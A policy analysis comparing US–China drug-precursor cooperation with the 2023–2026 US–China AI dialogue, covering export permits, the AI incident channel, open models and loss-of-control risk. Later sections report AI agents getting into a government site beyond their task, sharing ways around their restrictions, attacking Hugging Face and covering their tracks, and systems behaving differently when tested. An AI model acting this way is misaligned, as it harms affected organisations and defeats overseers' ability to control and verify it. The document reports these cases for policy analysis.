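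Xinhua reported in September 2026 that China requires export permits for 41 chemicals going to Myanmar, Laos and Afghanistan, and for 18 going to North America. Both lists are based on the Ministry of Commerce's *Interim Provisions on Administration of the Export of Precursor Chemicals*, which took effect on 1 September 2005. Its stated purpose is to keep precursors out of particular countries where people would use them to make drugs.

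The written rules are demanding. An exporter needs the importing government's approval, a copy of the contract, and proof of lawful use, which can be either an official certificate from the importing country or a guarantee from the buyer. Each licence covers one batch and one customs declaration. Officials who neglect their duties can face prosecution.

The regulation also lets five Chinese agencies add chemicals or countries by issuing a notice. They used this power in November 2025 to add the United States, Mexico and Canada, according to Global Sanctions' *China adds US, Mexico & Canada adds precursor chemicals to export control* (2025). For twenty years, therefore, Beijing had a legal way to require permits for precursor exports to Mexico. During much of the dispute over non-scheduled chemicals, it told Washington that it could not act against sales of products that were legal in China.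 It could not easily have prosecuted every past sale. It could have required permits for future ones without passing a new law, but it lacked a reason to do so.

The lists have also grown at different times. In April 2024 China added 24 chemicals to the Asian permit list, which then covered only Myanmar, Laos and Afghanistan, according to China Daily's *Control of precursor chemical exports tightened*. If officials removed nothing, that more than doubled the list. There was no leaders' summit around that time, although China was tightening other drug controls as part of its renewed cooperation with Washington. The North American list has grown only around meetings between Trump and Xi, as the dates in Associated Press' *China expands export control on drug precursors ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) show. The 41 chemicals on the Asian list did not change on either of the last two occasions,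 and China Daily's *China updates export control list of precursor chemicals* describes the May 2026 notice as maintaining them.

A longer list does not prove stricter control. The list of 41 chemicals covers countries that produce several kinds of drugs, and it has had two decades to grow. Afghanistan is also a weaker example of Chinese self-interest than Myanmar or Laos, because it shares only a short, remote border with China. A permit system that relies on the importing government works poorly in Myanmar, where armed groups control many drug-producing areas.

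The evidence on enforcement is mixed. For years China rejected criticism over the chemicals that went into Asian methamphetamine, using the same argument about non-scheduled substances that it made to Washington. Felbab-Brown reports that it then tightened its domestic rules even for some non-scheduled substances, began monitoring and interception, and worked more closely with the police of at least some neighbours. Beijing took those steps without anything like the tariff deal at Busan, as the model predicts for a country with more at stake, but it did not take them quickly.

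Felbab-Brown also says that Chinese police cooperation in Southeast Asia remains selective and subordinate to China's geopolitical interests. Beijing rarely goes after the leaders of the big crime syndicates, which dominate the region's methamphetamine trade and cultivate Chinese officials by promoting China's interests abroad. The Mekong countries have at least 74 special economic zones, and police and drug experts believe that organised crime is active in many of them. She found no sign that Beijing was interested in sharing intelligence about Chinese suspects there. So China has more to gain from enforcement in Southeast Asia than from policing fentanyl exports, but it has more powerful people to confront. China's own exposure seems to have made the rules less dependent on diplomacy, but it has done much less to free enforcement from politics.

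China has sometimes been the country asking for help. According to its national drug report for 2019, Chinese customs seized 252 kilograms of cannabis from North America in 268 cases, while parts of North America were legalising the drug. China also spent a decade asking UN member states to put ketamine, which had become a serious problem in East Asia, under the strictest international controls, but the effort failed in 2015. Hospitals use ketamine as an anaesthetic, so the controls would have burdened many countries that did not share China's problem.

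## 2023 to 2026: AI talks between the same two governments

The Woodside summit of November 2023 led to two sets of talks, one on drugs and one on AI. The Counternarcotics Working Group first met within eleven weeks. The first AI meeting took place six months after the summit and was the only one before Joe Biden left office.

### Geneva, May 2024

That meeting took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology policy at the National Security Council, led the American delegation with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology. Yang Tao, who led the Chinese side, was a specialist in relations with the United States rather than in technology. He ran the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, and his delegation also included officials responsible for science, industry, economic planning and the internet.

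American officials told reporters beforehand that they would not negotiate over measures to protect American technology, chiefly export controls on advanced chips. By its own account, China still objected to American restrictions on its AI industry, and it argued that the UN should be the main forum for governing AI. The White House said the two sides had exchanged views on AI safety and that the Americans had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The delegations issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting. The two governments discussed a second round when Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, visited Beijing that August, but they never held it.

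Washington had revived drug cooperation partly by removing the forensic institute from its trade blacklist. It had no similarly small concession to make on AI. Beijing wanted the chip controls relaxed, but American officials considered them essential to staying ahead of China.

### The statement on nuclear weapons

The talks had a more definite result at leader level on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, and shortly before the Geneva meeting an American arms-control official had publicly urged China and Russia to match it.

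Within about six months, China had therefore done what Washington asked, with no known concession in return, as the bargaining model would predict. A nuclear war started by a software error would be a catastrophe for China too, and Beijing probably had no plan to let a machine launch its missiles, so it gave up little by promising not to.

Neither government can check whether the other is keeping this promise, because neither will let the other inspect its nuclear command system. The statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but sets no limits on AI in the warning systems that would alert a president to an attack. A leader could therefore have only a few minutes to act on a mistaken computer warning and still formally be in control of the decision.

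### A year without talks

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and the two governments apparently held no official AI talks that year. In July 2026 Reuters treated the talks then being planned as the first official ones under Trump, according to Asia Times (2026). China's commerce ministry also called the AI discussion held that September the "first".

Both governments pursued AI diplomacy in 2025, but mostly against each other. In July, the White House published an AI plan, *Winning the Race*, which recommended countering Chinese influence in international bodies. Three days later, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a new global organisation for cooperation on AI. When Trump and Xi met in Busan that October, the Chinese account listed AI among several promising areas for cooperation, but their deal covered precursors, tariffs, rare earths and soybeans.

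Drug cooperation survived the change of president much better than the AI talks did, and China introduced new controls in both mid-2025 and November. One reason may be that drug police in the two countries already worked together regularly, including through an intelligence exchange that dates from 2002. No comparable group of officials existed for AI. But the comparison is imperfect because Trump also made fentanyl a top priority and had little interest in negotiating limits on AI.

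### From Beijing to New York

AI returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. An analysis from Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, credits the summit with moving AI into a more practical framework for strategic dialogue. Specialists consulted by Stanford University's DigiChina project were more guarded. The project's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes the promise of the newly announced channels as "uncertain". Liu (2026) writes in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* that the two governments described the summit differently, with Washington advertising deals and Beijing a doctrine, and that they meant different things by stability.

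Plans for formal AI talks became public in July. Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration had asked for the talks because it feared losing its lead, and that they pointed to AI partnerships China had just formed with 28 countries. In early September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

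Less than two weeks later, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington. The two men, their governments' chief trade negotiators, spent the weekend of 19 and 20 September discussing tariffs, the new Board of Trade and AI. Afterwards Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). Bessent compared AI to other cross-border activity that benefits from more transparency. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI".

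China's commerce ministry gave a slightly fuller account on 24 September. Its spokesman said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, during the eighth round (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). AI had moved, at least on the Chinese side, from the diplomats and security officials who handled it in 2024 to the trade talks.

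### Two names for the same dialogue

Trump and Xi approved the plan in Washington that week, and each government published its own list of results. China's Foreign Ministry published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh. The two sides would establish a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November, and set up "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The sixth item, on drugs, lists results already achieved, including dozens of arrests in the two countries.

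The American fact sheet calls the same forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and describes the channel as one for "SI incidents" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to use it, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

This is probably a dispute over branding. Bessent has used "superintelligence" for today's technology, so the two governments most likely mean the same systems. Researchers normally use the term for systems far more capable than people, and if someone read the American text that way, the channel would cover much less than one for AI incidents in general. The two governments' texts on the dialogue and the channel are otherwise closer than their accounts of the drug agreement at Woodside, when only Washington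 mentioned fentanyl. Neither text defines an incident.

Assessments of the summit differed. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Limits of Trump and Xi's Photo-Op Summit* (2026), the Asia specialist David Sacks wrote that it had produced no breakthrough on AI. Some people had wanted the two governments to slow development and agree on safeguards, and others had wanted Washington to press China over distillation, a way of training one model on the outputs of another. The summit instead produced a dialogue and a channel. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also saw no major breakthrough, but they valued the working groups, which could keep disputes from escalating. The drug record partly supports the second view. The Counternarcotics Working Group also began as little more than a promise to meet, and China scheduled three more fentanyl precursors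 within ten months of Woodside. But Washington had brought that group specific requests about chemicals, sellers and customer checks.

### What Bessent promised

Bessent described the American plans in a speech in New York on 10 November. The dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of them. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that he also expected them to set up a direct channel for promptly alerting each other to serious incidents involving their own models. He warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about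 the differences between the countries.

The testing exchange would be the most substantial part of this if it happened, since it would give technical staff on both sides a reason to meet regularly. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), however, the public Chinese summary does not mention testing or human oversight. These were American expectations, much as the reduced flow of chemicals after Woodside had been. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, thought cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though distrust could hold back even those.

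Neither government has said who will staff the channel, what counts as a serious incident, or what the country receiving an alert should do. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. He cited Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow as a model.

A recent case shows why the threshold for alerts matters. In June 2026 an OpenAI model in an internal training and evaluation exercise gained access to non-public parts of an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. Because the model was American, Washington might owe Beijing an alert under Bessent's November description if it judged the incident serious. Under his September description, which covered incidents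 that could affect national security, it probably would not. Australia, the affected country, is not a party to the channel. In a case like this the company knows first, so the American government can warn Beijing only if the company has told it.

### The November round

The "next exchange" was due in November, but on November 17 EconoTimes noted that the governments had not announced a separate date for it. Two days later Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. They discussed AI, and Bessent had said beforehand that their meeting would advance the new dialogue. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate round. The governments may have counted the presidents' conversation as the exchange, or negotiators may have met without publicity.

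Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day, he said he would not allow strong regulations meant to control or suppress the technology.

Bessent reported the other agreement on television the day after the meeting. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said it covered "any military decisions" that AI makes, then said both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version is much narrower, because it would allow an autonomous drone to choose its own targets once a commander had ordered the operation. Either version would go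 further than the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But Biden and Xi's governments both published the Lima commitment, while this one rests on Bessent's remarks in an interview. Xi's remarks in Shenzhen are compatible with Bessent's account but don't confirm it. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi urged Washington to work with Beijing on the security risks of AI and wanted people to stay in charge of it.

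Xi's remarks also complicate the comparison with fentanyl, where Washington made nearly all the requests. On AI, Washington proposed the incident channel, but Beijing has been more willing, at least in public, to discuss joint rules.

### How the design compares with drug cooperation

| Feature | Drug cooperation | AI talks |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Woodside, November 2023, after earlier police contact | Woodside, then a new start at the 2026 summits |
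| Lead officials | Drug and security officials, with police, customs and prosecutors | Diplomats and security officials in 2024, trade negotiators in 2026 |
| Link to trade | A tariff cut in return for export permits in 2025 | Discussed in the trade talks, with no announced exchange |
| Commitments outsiders can check | Control lists, permit rules, court verdicts | The holding of meetings |
| Record in a crisis | Suspended in August 2022 over Taiwan | No test yet on that scale |

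Presidents started both efforts, which helped at first because officials in either capital could act without fear of looking soft. But progress then depends on presidents staying interested. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, which Bessent called historic, and they planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Nobody knows how much of the AI dialogue would continue in a year without summits. China's export permit list has grown only around such meetings, which is not an encouraging precedent.

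Staffing is the biggest practical difference. The Counternarcotics Working Group connected agencies that already did similar work. A DEA officer with a lead about a chemical company knew which ministry in Beijing to send it to. Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice-Premier He can agree that a channel should exist, but they will not monitor it themselves day and night. Someone has to receive an alert, judge whether it is credible and reach the people who can act on it, and those people may work for a private company.

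The closest equivalent in drug cooperation is a direct line that the two governments agreed on in June 2024 to warn each other about newly detected drugs. A laboratory can identify a new drug, and a chemist in the other country can confirm the finding from a sample. AI incidents are harder to describe and much more embarrassing to report, because an alert may reveal what a country's best models can do or how poorly a company controls them. A government that reports nothing may have had no incidents, or it may have withheld them. China stopped sending incident reports to the INCB for years and resumed when it wanted better relations. Reporting through a channel that only carries alerts could follow the same pattern. An agreed list of reportable events, with a deadline for each, would at least make it possible to say afterwards that a government had broken the agreement.

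Including AI in the trade talks gives the negotiators something to offer. But Washington has no AI equivalent of the fentanyl tariff, which it was able to cut at Busan in exchange for permits. Beijing mainly wants better chips, and on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again, including those on Chinese companies that rent computing power in other countries. Bessent said afterwards that the agreement on military AI had nothing to do with competition. That may be true of the subject matter, but the same people are negotiating both, and the trade truce they are working under expires on 10 January 2027.

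The summit went ahead despite the new chip controls. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi even met Trump at the airport. This is mildly encouraging, although Xi was hosting the region's leaders that week and had strong reasons to avoid a quarrel. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the chip controls, the unfinished tariff deal and politics in Washington to keep testing relations.

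Taiwan is the greater danger to the AI dialogue. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States because of American arms sales to the island. Sacks reports that a further sale worth $14 billion is pending and that Beijing wants to delay it indefinitely. If the sale goes through, China could easily cancel the AI dialogue, as it did drug cooperation in 2022. It would lose nothing it depends on, at least until the dialogue produces something it values.

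The incident channel needs separate protection because the two governments would need it most in a crisis. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. Both governments' texts from September list the channel separately from the dialogue, so China could in principle suspend the talks and keep the line open. The DEA's offices in China are a modest precedent, since they stayed open throughout the suspension of 2022 and 2023, though they had little to do. The two militaries also agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. If an AI system caused an incident that looked like an attack, officials would need to know whether to use the incident channel or the military line.

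## Which AI risks resemble fentanyl and which do not

The AI dialogue that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 is supposed to cover AI risks in general, but unequal threat perception affects some of these risks far more than others. China loses almost nothing if a criminal in Europe uses a free Chinese model to break into a hospital's computers. But if a laboratory in either country loses control of a very capable AI system, people in both countries may suffer.

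### How the two governments rank the dangers

Neither government has published a ranking of AI risks, so outsiders must infer one from documents, speeches and rules. Binding rules are the best guide, because a government that burdens its own companies to reduce a risk probably takes that risk seriously.

China's fullest statement on AI risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, released in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, count nearly thirty risks in it. The framework warns that terrorists could use AI systems to learn about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and it recommends keeping sensitive material on these weapons out of training data. On loss of control, it says humans should keep the final decision at critical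 stages and suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Sheehan and Singer think the document is mainly for Chinese officials and companies, which makes it better evidence of real concern than a speech at the UN.

But Framework 2.0 is voluntary. Sheehan and Singer say that control over politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules. The first standards based on the original framework covered the labelling of AI-generated content. A new article in China's cybersecurity law requires the state to strengthen AI risk prevention but gives companies no detailed duties, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. The legislature put an AI law on its work plans for 2025 and 2026 without publishing a draft. China has therefore done much less about catastrophic risks than its stated concern would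 suggest, though guidance can become regulation quickly there. Ten days after releasing Framework 2.0, the standards body invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading AI risks.

American policy is also inconsistent. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 called for government tests of advanced models for cyber, chemical and biological dangers, and better screening of synthetic DNA orders. A later executive order set up a framework for companies to work with the government on their models' risks, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Yet in September 2026 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and two days later he posted "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg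 (2026) contrasts this with Trump's Treasury secretary, who had just proposed AI incident alerts to China.

Washington has put most effort into export controls on chips, which suggests that the AI danger it ranks highest is China overtaking it.

| Danger | Washington | Beijing | Where the harm would fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Proposes alerts, but the president opposes strong regulation | Leaders call for human control, mostly through non-binding guidance | Both countries |
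| AI-aided cyberattack | High, and partly blamed on China | High, and rising with the ability of American models | Wherever defences are weak |
| Biological misuse | Model testing and DNA screening in the 2025 plan | A named risk in the 2025 framework | Both countries, if a disease spreads |
| Military accidents | Promise on nuclear decisions | The same promise | Both countries |
| Threats to political stability | Low | Highest, judging by binding rules | Mainly the Communist Party's rule |

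The military row rests on little evidence. We can learn hardly anything about how the Chinese armed forces see AI from an internet regulator's framework, and the nuclear promise was easy to make.

### Open models and precursors

Among AI risks, the open models that Chinese companies release most closely resemble fentanyl precursors. This comparison is an inference from the records on fentanyl and AI, since the officials who worry about open models have not been writing about drugs.

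The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone can download the model, run it privately and alter it. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the developer loses control once the weights are public. Customers use a closed model through the developer's own service, so the developer can watch for abuse and cut people off. Washington hoped customer checks would do roughly the same for chemicals. The spread of Chinese open models shows the limits of safeguards that only a developer can apply, according to Hall (2026) in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*.

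An open model, like most precursors, is a lawful product with many ordinary uses. Its supplier may not know what a user intends, and the victims of any misuse may live on another continent.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described such harm on 24 November 2026 in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, saying it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed attackers' lower costs largely to hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The frameworks are programs, designed for testing defences, that let AI agents carry out attacks. The resellers sell unauthorised access to closed models. One framework, Artex, was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October, and the FBI says that both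 criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. In an earlier assessment, the NCSC had expected capable open models to help attackers build such tools.

The NCSC did not say where the open models in its warning came from. Many were probably Chinese, since Chinese companies make the best ones. But the agency said that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. These attacks have done far less harm than fentanyl. Organisations can also protect themselves by fixing their software, an option with no equivalent for someone who takes a counterfeit pill.

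### The exemption in China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. They would ban the export of AI for generating malicious code and restrict AI for finding software vulnerabilities, according to Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. The draft also restricts the core technology of large models. Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国"AI禁令"震动全球*, reports that a model would qualify if it met any one of three tests:

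- its training took at least 10^26 calculations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model;
- it is among the ten most capable models in the world.

China's draft revision of its technology export restrictions largely exempts open models. The draft excludes technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports. For new open releases, the commerce ministry promised automatic permits that would let a company export almost as soon as it files, according to CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

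Rong concludes that the open versions of Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro would face no real restriction, even though the first two are above the parameter limit and the third is below it but in the top ten. ERNIE 5.0, a closed model above the same limit, could not use the exemption.

The policy makes more sense as a way to keep valuable technology in Chinese hands than as a way to prevent misuse. It is most lenient toward models that anyone can copy and alter, which is backwards for preventing misuse, but a company that has published its model has no secret left for a foreign buyer to acquire. Rong traces the policy partly to Manus, a start-up that developed an AI agent in China, moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion before Beijing blocked the deal.

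The result resembles China's old position on non-scheduled chemicals, but the draft gives Beijing new leverage over its own companies. Since 16 October, exporters of the listed technologies have had to register in advance. DeepSeek and MiniMax both registered and then went ahead with open releases and foreign licensing within a week, according to *谭谈："中国AI禁令"是怎么回事*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster. Officials could one day refuse to register a model that had failed a safety test, much as they eventually used their 2005 export rules against fentanyl precursors.

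### How open models differ from chemicals

Beijing should find it much easier to supervise AI developers than chemical sellers, and it could hardly claim to be unable to find the developers. One research firm linked about 1,500 Chinese businesses to the fentanyl trade. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*, an entry in an essay contest, counts only about two dozen frontier AI labs in the two countries combined, most with ties to the state.

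Regulators would have to act earlier on AI models than on fentanyl precursors. Police who miss one shipment of a precursor can still stop the next, because traffickers need a constant supply. A published model never runs out, so a ban imposed after its release would do little good. Even if Beijing held back its most dangerous models, attackers could turn to older ones or to another country's, much as traffickers switch chemicals.

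Open models also help some of the people they endanger. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. Roytburg reports that its chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council that safeguards on closed American models had blocked his team from using them for defence, so the team fought the attack with an open Chinese model. Chinese companies' sales of fentanyl precursors do not make Americans safer in any similar way. Washington's own plan of July 2025 encourages developers to publish open models, so it would be awkward for Washington to ask Beijing to ban them.

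### China's exposure to its own models

A House committee found that Chinese police aggressively prosecute drug trafficking at home but largely leave exports alone. That division would be harder to maintain with software, because a criminal in Shanghai can download the same file as a criminal in London. Sheehan and Singer describe Framework 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open models. It says these models will make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'", and that a flaw in one model could spread to everything other developers build on it. Framework 2.0 proposes only to assess such flaws more thoroughly, a remedy Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying.

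In explaining the draft, the commerce ministry also said that AI-generated malicious code could hit China's own critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and that non-state groups might obtain it (CCTV News). Beijing was already worried about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to AsiaOne. In July 2026 officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The Trivium China Podcast described Beijing at that point as trying to balance security risks against the competitiveness of its models. The October draft placed almost no restrictions on open releases, so Beijing seems to have put competitiveness first for now.

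Cyber misuse partly resembles fentanyl, because China is exposed to cyberattacks but may be less exposed than other countries. Its police could ignore hackers who attack only foreigners, and its government could concentrate on defending its own networks.

Biological misuse of AI resembles fentanyl much less, even if the same open model is involved, because a contagious disease could reach China wherever someone released it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, which is otherwise sceptical of Beijing, says that a biological weapon developed with AI by a non-state group could be catastrophic for both countries. China's draft export list includes technology related to pathogens (Xie and Huang), which may reflect the same fear or just a wish to protect Chinese biotechnology.

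### Loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop it. Mild examples occurred in 2026. That spring, OpenAI's agents turned an abandoned German software wiki into a message board, according to *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus. They posted about 18,000 times, sharing ways to get around their restrictions. Nearly 700 agents took part in the later attack on Hugging Face and then covered their tracks. A more capable system could do far more damage, and there is no obvious reason the damage would stay within one country.

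Some writers conclude that China is a natural partner here. A Townhall commentary argues that a dangerous system at a Chinese company increases the risk to Beijing, just as one at an American company increases the risk to Washington, and that this mutual threat is a foundation for cooperation even without trust. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University takes a similar view of the incident channel, which he says requires an acknowledgement of shared vulnerabilities but not strategic trust (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). If they are right, Beijing in the bargaining model would cooperate to protect itself, and Washington would not have to offer anything in return.

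But two governments that would suffer equally from a disaster can perceive the threat very differently if they disagree about how likely it is. Suppose a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm to each country, and a safety measure would halve the chance of it but impose a burden on Beijing equal to 10 units. If Washington puts the chance at 10 percent, it expects the measure to spare the United States 50 units of harm. If Beijing puts the chance at 1 percent, it expects the measure to spare China only 5 units, which is less than the burden, so it refuses.

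Unlike with fentanyl, evidence could change Beijing's decision. If Chinese officials raised their estimate to 3 percent, the measure would be worth 15 to them, and they would adopt it without any concession. In the earlier fentanyl example, tripling Beijing's estimate did not change its decision. A serious AI accident, or a convincing experiment in a Chinese laboratory, could therefore persuade Beijing to act without a concession, which years of American overdose figures could not do.

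Even if both governments agreed about the danger, each might still wait for the other to act first. Chinese restraint protects China only from Chinese systems, and the incidents of 2026 came from an American company. A government that thinks the danger is ten years away also has a reason to spend those years catching up.

Beijing may not be less worried about AI risk than Washington. Standing next to Trump at the White House in September, Xi said that AI must develop "always under human control". According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote that Framework 2.0 aims to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. But Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China gave development more weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice". Trump's public statements suggest that he does too, and equal threat perception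 is little help if neither government is very worried.

### Dangers that Beijing takes more seriously

Washington wanted Beijing to restrain Chinese companies over fentanyl, and Beijing may have at least as much reason to want Washington to restrain American companies over loss of control of AI, because they have the most capable models. The commentary on the rogue agents stresses that neither incident involved a Chinese model, laboratory or engineer. If China asked for stricter supervision of OpenAI or Anthropic, it would be asking the American government to burden an industry that Washington values, partly for the safety of foreigners. Trump has already rejected strong regulation. The comparison with Beijing's refusal to require customer checks is unflattering to Washington but imperfect, because Americans would also benefit from supervision of their own laboratories.

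Political stability is a clearer case of reverse asymmetry. The Communist Party fears AI systems that spread ideas it cannot control, and when its officials speak of human control of AI, they partly mean control by the party. Washington treats most of this content as free speech. Its July 2025 plan called for testing Chinese models for party talking points and censorship, so each government sees a danger in something the other considers proper. If Beijing made political filters on American models a condition of safety cooperation, Washington would almost certainly refuse, and American law gives it little power over such speech.

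Beijing also fears safety rules themselves. A Bloomberg column republished by Jewish World Review reports that Yuyuan Tantian warned that AI safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. In July Xi called for human control of AI while opposing "overstretching the national security concept". The fear has some basis, although such complaints are often self-serving and American officials tend to dismiss them as such. The Council on Foreign Relations article recommends combining safety talks with "maximum pressure", including tighter export controls and the largest possible American lead. A Chinese official who read it could reasonably wonder whether Washington really wanted the talks or the pressure.

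### Where the analogy fails

The largest difference between fentanyl precursors and AI is the value of the industry to China. Precursors earn China very little, and no important company depends on them. AI matters to China's economy and armed forces, and Chinese companies are catching up with American ones. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October 2026 that the best Chinese models were about 3 percent behind American ones on benchmark scores, down from 15 percent earlier in the year, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept an agreement on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. In the fentanyl model, Washington could easily offer Beijing more than Beijing lost through enforcement. For a serious limit on AI, there may be no offer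 that both governments would accept.

Verification is also harder for the most dangerous AI risks. US officials can read a Chinese drug control list, and American chemists can test what customs officers seize. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, told a Brookings audience that arms control was not yet a suitable framework for AI. He cited the two countries' different views of the risks and a lack of the data that such negotiations need.

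Open models are a partial exception, because anyone can download and test them. Yuyuan Tantian points out that testing a model for dangers takes far less computing power than training one, so many institutions can do it. That is a fair argument for openness, but the tests are unreliable. At the same event as Lewis, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment mentioned systems that may behave differently once they detect that they are being tested. Outsiders cannot test unreleased models at all, and an accident may well begin with one. Loss of control is therefore among the hardest risks to verify, even though it is where the two countries' interests overlap most.

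AI also changes faster than drug markets. A model can go from record-breaking to obsolete in less time than China took to schedule three internationally controlled precursors. The draft export controls partly address this, since a limit based on the world's ten best models changes as models improve, while one based on a fixed number of parameters does not. In an emergency, officials might have only hours to respond. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

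Finally, drug cooperation was based on the 1988 UN convention, so Washington could hold Beijing to an existing obligation. No treaty lists dangerous AI capabilities, and the closest thing to an expert consensus is advisory. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre, suggests organising the talks around the categories in the International AI Safety Report: misuse by non-state groups, malfunctions and systemic risks. China has also founded a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization whose 29 members include no major Western democracy, so China and the United States may not agree on where to negotiate.

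Researchers have done some of the preparatory work. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, another contest entry, argues that joint research on AI governance intensified while official cooperation was breaking down. One of its examples is a dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua that produced a shared glossary of AI terms. The glossary is not binding, but it could be useful to the two governments, which cannot yet define an incident.

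### Lessons for the AI talks

The fentanyl record supports keeping emergency communication separate from other disputes. Beijing cut off drug cooperation in 2022 because of a visit to Taiwan, and Baldwin, the former DEA attaché, wants cooperation that can "outlast diplomatic shocks". The Bloomberg column likewise argues that existential risks from AI cannot become bargaining chips.

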